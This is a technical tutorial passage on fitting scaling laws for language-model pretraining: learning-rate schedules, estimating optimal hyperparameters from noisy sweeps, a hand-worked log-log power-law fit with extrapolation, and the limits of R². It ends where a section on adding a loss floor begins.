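Models of different sizes can keep the same ratio of width to depth. In the DiLoCo models, the width is always about 85 times the number of layers. In the OpenEuroLLM models, this ratio rises from 32 to 85, so part of any trend in N could come from the change in shape. Schaipp also reports that the larger OpenEuroLLM models used a different β₂, the Adam setting that Porian and colleagues found to matter at small batch sizes. He suspects such differences in setup explain why his fits differ between the two data sets.

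The developer must choose whether to use the same weight decay and warmup values in every run or set them by the same rule. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so older updates fade. Charles and colleagues set it to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, so the time updates take to fade grows in proportion to the length of the run. Since T = D/B, doubling the batch size at fixed D doubles the weight decay, so a sweep over batch size also changes weight decay.

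Both studies fixed the number of warmup steps, so warmup's share of the run varies. With 65,536 tokens per batch, 1,000 warmup steps are 9% of the run for the 35-million-parameter model and 0.1% for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. With 262,144 tokens per batch, the share for the small model rises to 37%. The long warmup puts large batches at a disadvantage in small models, which may make the best batch size appear to grow faster with N than it does. Ajroldi and colleagues limited the problem by excluding any run in which warmup would exceed 30% of the tokens, so they could use their largest batch only with budgets of 30 billion tokens or more.

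Warmup can also change which learning rate looks best. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) tuned warmup and learning rate together for models of 60 to 350 million parameters, keeping the rate constant after warmup. In runs of 128,000 steps, the best warmups lasted 30,000 to 50,000 steps. Capping warmup at 1,000 steps made high learning rates do worse and sometimes changed the best rate. A short fixed warmup, as in both designs, may therefore lead to an underestimate of the best learning rate, although most of the paper's comparisons were done without a final decay.

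### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

After warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate from its peak along half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula, here with W for the number of warmup steps:

η_t = η_min + ½·(η_max − η_min)·(1 + cos(π·(t − W)/(T − W)))

The learning rate formula includes the total number of steps T, so the developer must choose the length of the run in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues had pointed out that a checkpoint from the middle of a run cannot replace a shorter run. Extending a finished run also works badly, because the learning rate is by then too low for much progress and raising it again causes spikes in the loss. The developer therefore has to train from scratch for each token budget.

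A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant after warmup and lowers it only in a final phase. The constant phase does not depend on the training length T, so the developer can train one model at a constant rate, save checkpoints, and start a separate decay from each. For the 6-billion-token budget in the OpenEuroLLM study, the decay starts from the checkpoint at 4.8 billion tokens and uses another 1.2 billion, while the main run continues at the constant rate. Nine separate runs would need 818 billion tokens, compared with 404 billion for one constant run to 240 billion tokens and nine decays. This is consistent with Ajroldi and colleagues' estimate that the schedule roughly halved the compute they needed.

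The saving is only useful if the final loss is no worse. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared the two schedules on a 210-million-parameter model and found almost identical losses when the decay took 20% of the steps. The two also matched in a small scaling study with models of 33 to 360 million parameters. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a 20,000-step decay slightly beat cosine in a 100,000-step run. In *IMU-1* (2026), a decay over 20% of the run matched cosine exactly, but one over 10% did worse than no decay. The losses in that comparison are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests coarse rounding, so both results are less precise than they look.

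The best peak learning rate differs between schedules, because a constant schedule keeps the rate at its peak for much longer. Hägele and colleagues found that the best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. The AliceAI team similarly doubled another developer's rate to compare it with the rate for its own linear schedule, but warned against treating the factor as a general conversion. A learning-rate law therefore applies only to the schedule used in the runs it was fitted to.

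### Whether the final decay can be skipped

The decays still use a lot of compute. Ajroldi and colleagues put them at roughly 78.6% of their total, though the schedule they describe implies at most about 41% (164 of the 404 billion tokens), so they may have counted differently. Without decays, every checkpoint of a constant-rate run would provide a data point with no extra training. Some studies do skip them. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) uses neither warmup nor decay, and the higher loss is acceptable there because the study only compares its runs with one another. Skipping the decay is safe for fitting if it would lower every loss by the same percentage, since this changes the prefactor but not the exponent or the best settings.

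Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, found that learning rate decay improved the loss by 2.45% (± 0.14) and left the best learning rate and batch size essentially unchanged. They concluded that developers can safely estimate all scaling laws without decay.

Ajroldi and colleagues tested this claim on their own runs and found that it didn't hold. The gain from decay was larger at high learning rates, with small batches, late in training and in large models. The best learning rate after decay was up to four times the best rate before it, and the best batch size was often smaller after decay, though less consistently. Their explanation is that the update noise from a high learning rate or a small batch helps the model explore but keeps the loss up until the decay removes that noise, so these runs look worse before the decay than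 they are.

The shift may be more than fourfold. Before decay, the best learning rate was always 0.00025, the lowest in the grid, so the true optimum may have been lower.

The two studies differ in many ways. Von Rütte and colleagues trained diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. They also used a different optimizer and no weight decay. They tested how learning-rate decay affects the optima on models of 25 and 85 million parameters. Their main sweep tried only two or three learning rates per batch size, spanning a factor of 1.5 to 4. If the test used the same rates, it could hardly have detected a fourfold shift. They also report the same gain from learning-rate decay at 3 and 10 billion parameters, but there they estimated the losses without decay by extrapolating from earlier in the run.

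For standard language models, the OpenEuroLLM result is more relevant, and it covers far more combinations of N and D. A learning-rate law fitted to runs without decay would probably give rates that are too low for a model trained with decay. A loss law fitted to those runs would be too shallow if the gain from decay keeps growing with model size. Skipping decay is easier to defend for dividing compute between model size and data, where Porian and colleagues obtained Hoffmann's answer with a constant learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues note that the gain from decay varies systematically, so a formula for it might eventually make the decay runs unnecessary.

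## Finding the best learning rate and batch size at each model size

Fitting the power laws requires a single best learning rate and batch size for each model size, estimated from the losses in a sweep. The simplest method is to take the settings of the run with the lowest loss. Near the optimum, however, changing the settings often alters the loss no more than changing the random seed does. Many studies therefore fit a smooth curve through several runs or average the settings of the best few.

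### How far apart two settings must be

In *Dobb*, Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured both the flatness of the curve and the noise. Their paper proposes a new optimizer, but they first tuned AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, at four model sizes from 62 to 354 million parameters. They spaced the learning rates by a factor of √2 and kept the batch at 491,520 tokens, so the best rates they found are for that batch size.

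To measure the noise, they trained the smallest model at five learning rates with two random seeds each. The root-mean-square difference in loss between the two seeds was 0.005, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.003 for a single run. Five pairs give only a rough estimate, but it is close to the 0.0027 that Ajroldi and colleagues measured.

The loss rose by 0.0023 times the square of the distance from the optimum, measured in steps of √2. The table compares this rise with the noise. Its last column assumes independent, normally distributed noise, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.003 = 0.0042.

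| Learning rate off by a factor of | Average rise in loss | Chance that a single run still beats one at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (√2) | 0.002 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 1.5% |

When a setting is a factor of 1.5 from the optimum, its average penalty is as large as the noise in one run, and it beats the optimum in almost one comparison in four. Single runs therefore cannot reliably distinguish settings within about that factor of the optimum. A developer would need about ten runs of each setting to rank the optimum above one that differs by a factor of √2 with 95% confidence. A difference of a factor of two is much easier to detect.

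Using the same seed throughout a sweep does not seem to remove the noise. Fong and colleagues changed only the learning rate within each sweep, yet the losses scattered around the fitted curves by 0.003, as much as they varied between seeds.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same flatness with different text and a batch about an eighth as large. It fitted a parabola in ln η at each model size. For AdamW, the coefficient k of the squared term averaged 0.019, the same as the figure from Fong and colleagues when converted to natural logarithms. The close match is partly luck, because k varied by about 18% between model sizes. For one of the paper's new optimizers, k was only half as large. The figures from Yang and colleagues also imply a k of about 0.010, if their logarithms are natural. On a curve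 that flat, the penalty would reach 0.003 only when the learning rate was off by a factor of 1.7.

### Taking the best run

Choosing the run with the lowest loss requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. It works well when neighboring settings differ in loss by much more than the noise, which happens if the learning rates are at least a factor of two apart and the optimum is close to one of them. However, the grid spacing limits how precisely this method can locate the optimum.

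With a finer grid, the run with the lowest loss is less likely to be the one at the best learning rate. Suppose the learning rates are √2 apart, as in the study by Charles and colleagues, and one of them is exactly the optimum. With the flatness and noise from Fong and colleagues, the run at the optimum has the lowest loss only 56% of the time. In the sweeps by Charles and colleagues, the best learning rate at 62 million parameters was 0.0050 with one seed and 0.0035 with the other. At 124 million, the two best rates gave losses less than 0.001 apart.

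Noise can also bias the choice if it is larger at some settings than at others. Ajroldi and colleagues, for example, saw more variation between seeds at high learning rates and small batch sizes. If five settings are equally good but one is three times as noisy as the others, the noisy one has the lowest loss 37% of the time instead of 20%. It also has the highest loss just as often, but a developer choosing the lowest loss ignores that. Taking the best run therefore somewhat favors high learning rates and small batches.

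The winner's recorded loss is also biased low, because noise helps decide which run wins the sweep. If all the settings are equally good and the noise is normal, the lowest loss is on average below the true value. The gap grows with the number of runs, from 0.56 standard deviations for two runs to 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 0.003, the winner of five such runs looks about 1.16 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0035 better than it is.

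In a real sweep, the bias is smaller because the runs are not all equally good. On the √2 grid just described, the winner's recorded loss is on average about 0.002 below its own expected loss. It is only about 0.001 below the best expected loss the model can reach, because the winner is often not the true optimum.

A bias of this size hardly affects a loss law fitted over a wide range. Lowering the loss by 0.0035 at only the smallest of the seven data-parallel models would change the exponent of −0.0953 by 0.0002. The bias matters more when developers compare two training recipes. Ferbach and colleagues estimate that, for their 2.4-billion-parameter model, a difference of 0.003 in loss corresponds to about 3% of the compute. A recipe tried with ten settings therefore has a small advantage over an equally good one tried with two. Training the winning settings again with a new seed removes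 the bias, since nobody selected the new run for its low loss.

Ajroldi and colleagues took the best settings from smoothed results but fitted their loss law to the lowest raw losses, because they did not want to add the uncertainty of the smoothing to it. Their loss law therefore keeps the selection bias, which is probably small compared with the range of losses they fitted.

### Fitting a parabola

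A parabola uses the losses on both sides of the best run to estimate where the minimum lies between the grid points. Suppose three learning rates are each r times the one before, the middle one is η₀, and the losses in increasing order of learning rate are L₋, L₀ and L₊. The parabola through these points, with ln η on the horizontal axis, has its minimum at

η\* = η₀·r^s, where s = ½·(L₋ − L₊)/(L₋ − 2L₀ + L₊)

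The loss there is

L\* = L₀ − (L₋ − L₊)²/(8·(L₋ − 2L₀ + L₊))

The same formulas give the best batch size at a fixed learning rate, with B in place of η. If L₋ − 2L₀ + L₊ is zero or negative, the fitted curve has no minimum.

For example, suppose a sweep gives losses of 2.815, 2.801 and 2.805 at learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002. Then L₋ − L₊ = 0.010 and L₋ − 2L₀ + L₊ = 0.018, so s = ½ × 0.010/0.018 = 0.28. The estimated optimum is 0.001 × 2^0.28 = 0.0012, and the loss there is 2.8003. Lowering the third loss by one standard deviation of noise, to 2.802, would raise the estimated optimum to 0.00135.

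Fitting a parabola takes at least three points, but a three-point fit cannot fully correct the error when noise gives the wrong run the lowest loss. When the middle loss is the lowest, s lies between −½ and ½, so the estimate stays within half a grid step of the middle run.

With more points, least squares averages out some of the noise. Given the curvature and noise that Fong and colleagues measured, a parabola through five runs spaced by √2 locates the optimum to within about 7% (one standard deviation), compared with about 17% for three runs at the same spacing. Spacing the three runs a factor of two apart reduces this error to 8%, because the differences in loss are much larger than the noise.

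Very widely spaced runs cause a different problem. Fong and colleagues saw their sweeps depart from a parabola beyond about two grid steps (a factor of two) from the optimum, so they used only the best run and the two on either side of it, although their two smallest models had nine learning rates each. Including runs further away would have reduced the random error but could have pulled the minimum to one side. Ferbach and colleagues fitted their parabolas to all the runs in each sweep, but they used the curves only to measure flatness, where this matters less.

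The parabola should be fitted with the learning rate η on a logarithmic axis. For example, suppose the loss is an exact parabola in ln η with its minimum at 0.001, and is measured at five learning rates from 0.00025 to 0.004, each double the one before. A least-squares parabola in η itself would put the minimum at 0.0019, because the highest rate is far from the others on a linear axis and largely determines the curve. This error occurs even without noise, and repeating the runs would not reveal it.

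### Fitting a surface in both settings

A parabola in one setting gives a conditional optimum. If a developer tunes the learning rate at one batch size and then the batch size at that learning rate, the result can still be far from the joint optimum, because the best learning rate changes with the batch size. A quadratic surface uses all the runs at once. With x = ln η and y = ln B, it is

L = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃x² + c₄y² + c₅xy

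The last term lets the best learning rate depend on the batch size. At a fixed batch size, the best value of x is −(c₁ + c₅y)/(2c₃), so the same fit also gives the conditional optima. The joint optimum is at

x\* = (c₂c₅ − 2c₁c₄)/(4c₃c₄ − c₅²)

y\* = (c₁c₅ − 2c₂c₃)/(4c₃c₄ − c₅²)

This point is a minimum only if c₃ and 4c₃c₄ − c₅² are both positive. If 4c₃c₄ − c₅² is close to zero, the surface is a long diagonal valley in which a larger batch with a higher learning rate does almost as well as a smaller batch with a lower one. A little noise can then move the estimated optimum a long way along the valley, but this raises the loss only slightly.

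In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fitted such surfaces to tune ordinary models for comparison with their own design, which lets developers switch off selected capabilities. They trained models of 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters. At each size, they tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size, with three seeds for each combination. A surface has six coefficients, so 12 runs from a single seed would leave only six spare data points. They pooled the seeds, which leaves 30.

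They also plotted, for each optimum, the range of settings whose predicted loss is within 0.1% of the lowest, which is a useful way to report flatness. For a loss of 3, the margin is 0.003, about the size of the seed noise in the other studies. With the curvature from Fong and colleagues, the learning rate range would extend a factor of 1.5 on either side of the optimum.

Ajroldi and colleagues fitted a surface for every combination of model size and token budget. They chose this over a separate parabola for each batch size because some batch sizes had only three or four learning rates, barely enough to fit a parabola. But the surface assumes that the loss curve is equally wide at every batch size and that the best learning rate moves steadily as the batch size grows. Either assumption can fail over their 64-fold range of batch sizes.

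Their equation uses η and B, not log η and log B. If they also fitted it in η and B, the optima could have the bias described above, because that example uses their five learning rates.

They tested the smoothing by repeating the sweep with four seeds for their 50-million-parameter model, trained on 6 billion tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the resulting optima.

| | Best run | Minimum of the surface |
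|---|---|---|
| Batch size (sequences) | 48.0 ± 18.5 | 44.4 ± 6.6 |
| Learning rate | 0.0020 ± 0 | 0.0017 ± 0.00026 |

The best run had a batch of 32 sequences with two of the seeds and 64 with the other two. Smoothing cut the spread by almost two thirds and barely changed the average. The best learning rate was 0.002 with all four seeds, but this agreement is little evidence of precision. The neighboring rates on the grid were 0.001 and 0.004, so a true optimum anywhere between about 0.0014 and 0.0028 would usually give the same result. The smoothed rate is 15% lower, so it shows no sign of the upward bias in the example, although the true optimum is unknown. The test covers only the smallest model and one token budget. It supports smoothing the batch size there but does not show whether the smoothed learning rates are accurate.

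For the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model, predictions from the smaller models' smoothed optima differed from the raw optima (the best runs) by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. They differed from the smoothed optima (the minima of the fitted surfaces) by only 28% and 10%.

Some of the improvement comes from removing the coarseness of the grid. Even a perfect prediction would differ by about 17% on average from the nearest point on a grid that doubles at each step, which could account for most of the 22% for batch size. But the power laws and the test values came from the same kind of surface, so any shared bias would make the predictions look more accurate than they are. Smoothing also left some noise. At 80 billion tokens, the best runs strayed from the overall trend and pulled the minimum of the surface toward lower learning rates.

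### Weighting the top few runs

Ferbach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each model size without fitting a curve to find the optimum. They first tried rates a factor of two apart, then refined the search around the best one in steps of 1.25 until at least two rates lay on each side of the minimum. In the power-law fit, they used the learning rates from the five runs with the lowest losses, weighted from 5 for the best run down to 1 for the fifth.

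The fit squares these weights, so within each model size they become 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. The best run has 45% of the total weight, and the best two have 75%. This is close to fitting a single optimum for each size, equal to the weighted average of its five log learning rates.

Averaging several of the best runs makes sense on such a fine grid because the result then depends less on one lucky run. Given the average curvature that Ferbach and colleagues measured for AdamW, a learning rate one grid step (a factor of 1.25) from the optimum raises the loss by only 0.001, and a rate two steps away raises it by 0.004. If the runs on this grid were about as noisy as those of Fong and colleagues, the order of the top five was largely a matter of chance.

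The method assumes that the top runs lie evenly on both sides of the optimum. It uses only the order of their losses, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. If the loss rises faster on the high side, the lower of two equally distant neighbors always ranks ahead of the higher. The top five, in order, would then be the optimum, one step below, one step above, two below and two above. Their weighted average is 5% below the optimum, even without noise. On a coarser grid the error would be larger, since five rates spaced by a factor of two reach a factor of four to either side.

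The average learning rate of the top five runs also cannot fall outside the range of the sweep. If the optimum is near the edge of the grid, most of those runs lie on one side of it, which shifts the average toward the middle of the grid. Requiring at least two learning rates on each side of the minimum limits this problem.

### Fitting all model sizes together

When each size has only a few runs, a separate parabola has to estimate its own curvature from very little data. Fong and colleagues instead fitted all four sizes at once, on the assumption that the curvature is the same for every model. With j as the position on the √2 grid, their formula is

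L = L\*(N) + a·(j − j\*(N))²

The fit uses a separate lowest loss L\*(N) for each model size and the same curvature a for all sizes. The best position j\*(N) follows a straight line in log N, so the fit estimates the power law for the learning rate in the same step. The fit has seven parameters: four lowest losses, one curvature, and the slope and height of the line. Fong and colleagues fitted these to 25 runs, five at each of the four sizes plus the five repeated runs.

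The table compares three ways of analyzing their sweeps. The last column comes from their fitted power law. All learning rates are in thousandths.

| Model size | Best run | Separate parabola | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 million | 5.00 or 3.54, depending on the seed | 4.16 | 4.19 |
| 124 million | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.80 |
| 219 million | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.51 |
| 354 million | 3.54 | 3.13 | 3.28 |

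The best run had the same learning rate at every model size from 124 to 354 million parameters. The optimal learning rate probably changes by less than one grid step over this range, so the change doesn't show up when comparing only the best runs.

Pooling helped most at 354 million parameters. The parabola fitted to that size alone gave a 68% interval of 2.43–3.60, while the interval at 219 million was 3.31–3.83. Both sweeps had five runs on the same grid, and Fong and colleagues assumed the same noise for both, so the interval at 354 million was probably wider because noise made its parabola too flat. With a shared curvature and a common trend, that interval narrowed to 3.11–3.45.

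The assumption of equal curvature looks reasonable but not exact. In the AdamW sweeps of Ferbach and colleagues, the curvature varied between model sizes with no clear trend. The resulting error is small if the runs are centered near the optimum. An 18% error in the curvature changes the distance between the middle of the sweep and the estimated optimum by roughly 18%, so if that distance is half a √2 step, the estimate moves by about 3%. The error grows if the sweep is off-center or if the curvature changes steadily with model size.

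A larger drawback of assuming a power law is that the formula forces the four optima in the pooled column onto a straight line in log space, so they cannot be used to test whether the true optima follow one. The assumption also accounts for part of the narrowing of the interval at 354 million. The fit matched the losses to within the noise, but on such flat curves a moderate bend in the trend could go unnoticed. A developer who wants to test the power law can share only the curvature across sizes and fit a separate optimum for each size. For these sweeps, that would take nine parameters instead of seven, still far fewer than the 25 runs.

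## Fitting the loss as a straight line in log space

After the sweeps, the developer has the lowest loss for each model size. The simplest law to fit to these losses is a pure power law, L = A·N^α, which is a straight line when log L is plotted against log N. The data-parallel runs of Charles and colleagues provide seven losses, few enough to fit by hand.

### The least-squares formulas

Let x = ln N and y = ln L for each model size. Least squares chooses the intercept a and the slope α that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

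S = Σ(yᵢ − a − α·xᵢ)²

Setting the derivatives of S to zero gives two linear equations, whose solution is

α = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

a = ȳ − α·x̄

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y, and the prefactor is A = e^a. As long as the models are not all the same size, S has exactly one minimum, which the formulas give directly, so the fit needs no starting values. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), Gutenberg and Richter used this method in the 1940s to estimate the exponent of their law.

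Adding a loss floor E removes this convenience, because the logarithm of E + A·N^α is not linear in the unknowns. A computer must then search for the best values from a starting guess. NIST's *Nonlinear Regression*, a guide to test problems for such software, warns that the search is very sensitive to that guess and can stop at a local minimum, a solution that is better than nearby ones but may not be the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues ran their search from 4,500 starting points. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) points out that even such a search does not show how far its answer is from the best one.

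The runs whose ln N is farthest from the average affect α most, because the formula weights each point in proportion to that distance. In the data-parallel runs, raising the loss by 1% at the smallest size would change α by 0.0017, while the same increase at 335 million parameters would change it by less than 0.0001.

### The seven losses worked by hand

The table lists the lowest losses that Charles and colleagues found, with their logarithms. The last two columns come from the fit below the table. The residual is ln L minus the fitted value of ln L, so a residual of 0.005 means the loss is about 0.5% above its fitted value.

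| Model size | ln N | Loss | ln L | Fitted loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 17.3709 | 3.485 | 1.2485 | 3.465 | +0.006 |
| 90 million | 18.3153 | 3.167 | 1.1528 | 3.167 | 0.000 |
| 180 million | 19.0085 | 2.950 | 1.0818 | 2.964 | −0.005 |
| 335 million | 19.6296 | 2.784 | 1.0239 | 2.794 | −0.003 |
| 550 million | 20.1254 | 2.653 | 0.9757 | 2.665 | −0.004 |
| 1.3 billion | 20.9856 | 2.460 | 0.9002 | 2.455 | +0.002 |
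| 2.4 billion | 21.5987 | 2.326 | 0.8442 | 2.315 | +0.005 |

The averages are x̄ = 19.5763 and ȳ = 1.0324. The smallest model, for example, is 2.205 below the average in x and 0.216 above it in y, so it contributes −0.476 to the sum of products and 4.864 to the sum of squares. Over all seven models, the sums are −1.2551 and 13.157. The slope is

α = −1.2551 / 13.157 = −0.0954

and the intercept is 1.0324 + 0.09539 × 19.5763 = 2.8998, so A = e^2.8998 = 18.17.

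Charles and colleagues published a slope of −0.0953 and a prefactor A of 18.129. The two prefactors differ by 0.2% because A is the fitted loss at N = 1, far below the smallest model. At that distance, changing the slope by 0.0001 changes ln A by 0.002. Over the range of the data, the two formulas agree to within 0.1%.

### What the residuals show

The residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve that flattens as it falls. The slope between models also flattens, from −0.102 between 35 and 180 million parameters to −0.095 between 180 and 550 million and −0.089 between 550 million and 2.4 billion.

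Seven points could fall into such a pattern by chance if the noise were large enough. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between random seeds, as large as the biggest residual here (0.020 in loss, at 35 million parameters). But the repeated runs by Fong and colleagues imply a standard deviation of only about 0.003.

The data support the smaller figure for seed noise. Adding a squared ln N term turns the line into a parabola and reduces the sum of squared residuals by 94%. The remaining scatter is about 0.0013 in ln L, or 0.004 in loss. If the seed noise were 0.02, the losses would not lie this close to a smooth curve, so the bend is very probably real. The parabola is useful for measuring the bend but not as a scaling law, because its predicted loss would start to rise at some very large model size.

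A loss floor would produce this kind of bend, since the loss flattens as it approaches the floor. The next step is to refit the same losses with a floor. However, when von Rütte and colleagues fitted power laws with a floor to their diffusion language models' loss as a function of compute, the floor was almost always close to zero, and they concluded that they could leave it out. The exceptions were the fits to unsmoothed losses, so the smoothing may have influenced the result.

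How Charles and colleagues count parameters also contributes to the bend. Their N includes the embedding table, which is almost half of the smallest model but 3% of the 2.4-billion-parameter one. The layers alone contain about 12 × (number of layers) × width² parameters, which gives 18.9 million for the smallest model and 2.36 billion for the largest tuned one. Fitting the same seven losses to these counts gives an exponent of −0.084 and residuals of −0.005, +0.002, +0.004, +0.002, 0.000, −0.002 and −0.002.

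With this count, the residuals are negative at the ends and positive in the middle, so the overall bend has changed direction. The sum of squared residuals is also about half as large, which is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' remark that leaving out embeddings gives cleaner trends. The pattern in the table is therefore good evidence that a straight line in total N is the wrong shape, but weaker evidence for a loss floor. The fixed warmup of 1,000 steps may also add to the bend by raising the smallest model's loss.

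### Extrapolating to 4 and 10 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues also trained data-parallel models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they did not use in the fit. To predict the loss at 10 billion, take ln(10¹⁰) = 23.0259, so that

ln L = 2.8998 − 0.09539 × 23.0259 = 0.7034

and L = 2.021. The table compares the predictions from three fits to the same seven losses with the results of training.

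| | 4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all parameters counted | 2.205 | 2.021 |
| Straight line, embeddings left out | 2.225 | 2.069 |
| Parabola, all parameters counted | 2.229 | 2.067 |
| Trained model | 2.224 | 2.090 |

With all parameters counted, the straight line underestimates the loss by 0.9% at 4 billion parameters and by 3.3% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues accurately describe the losses as predicted very well, within a few percentage points, but a few percent of loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The 10-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.090, which the line predicts for a model 30% smaller, with 7.0 billion parameters. Since compute grows as N² when D = 20N, that smaller model would have needed about half the compute.

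Part of the gap may come from poor tuning, because these two models used predicted settings instead of swept ones. Charles and colleagues trained the single-copy version of DiLoCo twice at 10 billion parameters, with settings predicted by two different fits, and got losses of 2.103 and 2.086. The difference of 0.017 is about a quarter of the data-parallel gap of 0.069. It may understate the effect of mistuning, because the better settings were not necessarily the best possible.

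Mistuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the curvature Fong and colleagues measured on much smaller models holds here, the learning rate would have to be wrong by a factor of almost seven to raise the loss by 0.069. Charles and colleagues trained six DiLoCo models at 10 billion parameters, using two sets of predicted settings for each of one, two and four copies. All six also finished above the straight line for their number of copies, by 3.3% to 4.7%. If mistuning were the only cause, all six would have to be badly tuned, whereas a bend in the true curve would affect them all.

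The parabola and the line without embeddings both come close to the trained model's loss at 4 billion parameters, and both leave a gap of about 0.02 at 10 billion. This suggests that about two thirds of the original gap comes from using a straight line in total N. The remaining 0.02 is about as large as the difference between the two single-copy DiLoCo runs, so mistuning could account for it, but the curve could also flatten more than the smaller models show. Only a sweep at 10 billion parameters could separate the two explanations.

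### What fitting in logarithms assumes about errors

Least squares on logarithms weights equal percentage errors equally. An error of 0.01 in loss is 0.29% at 35 million parameters and 0.43% at 2.4 billion. After squaring, the same absolute error counts 2.2 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest.

*Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) sets out when this weighting is the right one. Fitting in logarithms gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the values that make the observed data most probable, if the points are independent and their scatter in ln y is normally distributed with the same variance everywhere. In terms of the loss itself, the model is

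L = A·N^α·e^ε

where the random error ε is typically as large for big models as for small ones. If the noise instead added a similar absolute amount to every loss, the model would be L = A·N^α + ε, and least squares on the losses themselves would be better.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting*. They found the log conversion to be very common but call it "generally not advised" because it exaggerates errors at small values. This matters little for these losses, since the largest is only 1.5 times the smallest. Minimizing the absolute errors instead gives an exponent of −0.0961 and a predicted loss of 2.016 at 10 billion parameters, compared with −0.0954 and 2.021 from the log fit. The two predictions differ by 0.005, whereas allowing for the bend changes the prediction by almost 0.05. The choice between log and absolute errors can matter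 much more for quantities that vary widely, such as the best learning rate.

Neither version of least squares corrects for errors that all go in one direction. Because of the bend, the losses of neighboring models fall on the same side of the line, so their errors are not independent. The usual formulas for the slope's uncertainty assume independent errors, so they can understate the uncertainty of an extrapolation.

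A practical advantage of fitting in log space is that the exponent and the residuals don't depend on the unit of loss. Changing from nats to bits divides every loss by 0.693, which adds the same constant to every ln L, so only the prefactor changes, from 18.2 to 26.2.

### Why a high R² says little here

Many studies report R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(residuals²) / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

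For the seven losses, this is 1 − 0.000112/0.1198 = 0.9991. The value is high mainly because the loss falls by a third over the range while the residuals are about half a percent. Almost any smooth, steadily falling curve would give a high value over a range like this.

A high R² does not guarantee that a fit extrapolates well. Fitting a straight line to L instead of ln L against ln N gives an R² of 0.992, but that line reaches zero loss at about 11 trillion parameters, which is impossible for a model of natural language. Small differences in R² can also accompany meaningful differences in prediction. The parabola raises R² only from 0.9991 to 0.9999, but it changes the predicted loss at 10 billion parameters from 2.021 to 2.067.

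*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) warns against relying on log-log regression and R² to identify power laws. It concerns probability distributions estimated from histograms, where the noise in the logarithms is not normally distributed. The objection about noise does not apply directly to losses, but in both settings data that do not follow a power law can produce a high R².

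R² also depends on how researchers prepare the data. When von Rütte and colleagues fitted the best number of training tokens against compute for one type of diffusion model, smoothing those values before the fit raised R² from 0.93 to 0.99. The smoothing removed noise, but the higher R² is not additional evidence for a power law.

Seven points also provide little evidence about whether a line is the right shape, because fitting the slope and intercept leaves only five degrees of freedom. In the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, most of the studies that report their number of data points used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Plotting the residuals against ln N is quick and reveals the bend, which R² does not show. Testing the law on a larger model that was left out of the fit is better still.

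### What the exponent measures

The exponent of −0.0954 describes what happens when model size and data grow together. Suppose that, near some point, increasing ln N by a small amount lowers ln L by p times that amount with D held fixed, and increasing ln D lowers it by q times the increase with N held fixed. Under the rule D = 20N, ln D = ln 20 + ln N, so both logarithms increase by the same amount and the slope is

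α = −(p + q)

The seven runs determine only this sum. Values of 0.06 and 0.035 would fit them exactly as well as 0.03 and 0.065. The fitted line therefore cannot predict the loss of a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as many tokens.

For the same reason, the exponent can't be compared with Kaplan's 0.076, which describes how loss changes with model size alone, not counting embeddings. Kaplan's exponent for data, 0.095, matches the one fitted here only by coincidence, since it describes a single model trained on different amounts of text.

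The two results are much closer when compared on the same basis. Excluding embeddings lowers the exponent for the data-parallel runs from 0.095 to 0.084. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for N and D, fitted with exponents of 0.076 for model size and 0.103 for data, gives the slope when both grow. At the sizes and token budgets of the seven data-parallel runs, the formula gives a combined exponent between 0.081 and 0.084. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two studies used different text and counted D differently.

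The line can also be written in terms of compute. With D = 20N, C = 120·N², so the exponent is half as large:

L ∝ C^−0.048

Kaplan's compute exponent is 0.050. Comparing the compute exponents is fairer than comparing those for model size, because in both compute laws the model and its data grow together. However, the data-parallel runs divide each increase in compute equally between parameters and tokens, while on Kaplan's curve most of it goes to parameters.

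## Adding a loss floor and fitting the curve

The straight line through the seven data-parallel losses never levels off. It predicts a loss of 1 nat per token at about 16 trillion parameters and keeps falling toward zero beyond that. No model of ordinary text can get there, since the same opening can continue in many ways. A formula meant for a wide range of sizes therefore needs a constant that the loss approaches but never crosses:

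L = E + A·N^α

Here E is the loss floor and α is still negative, so the second term shrinks as N grows.

### What the floor means

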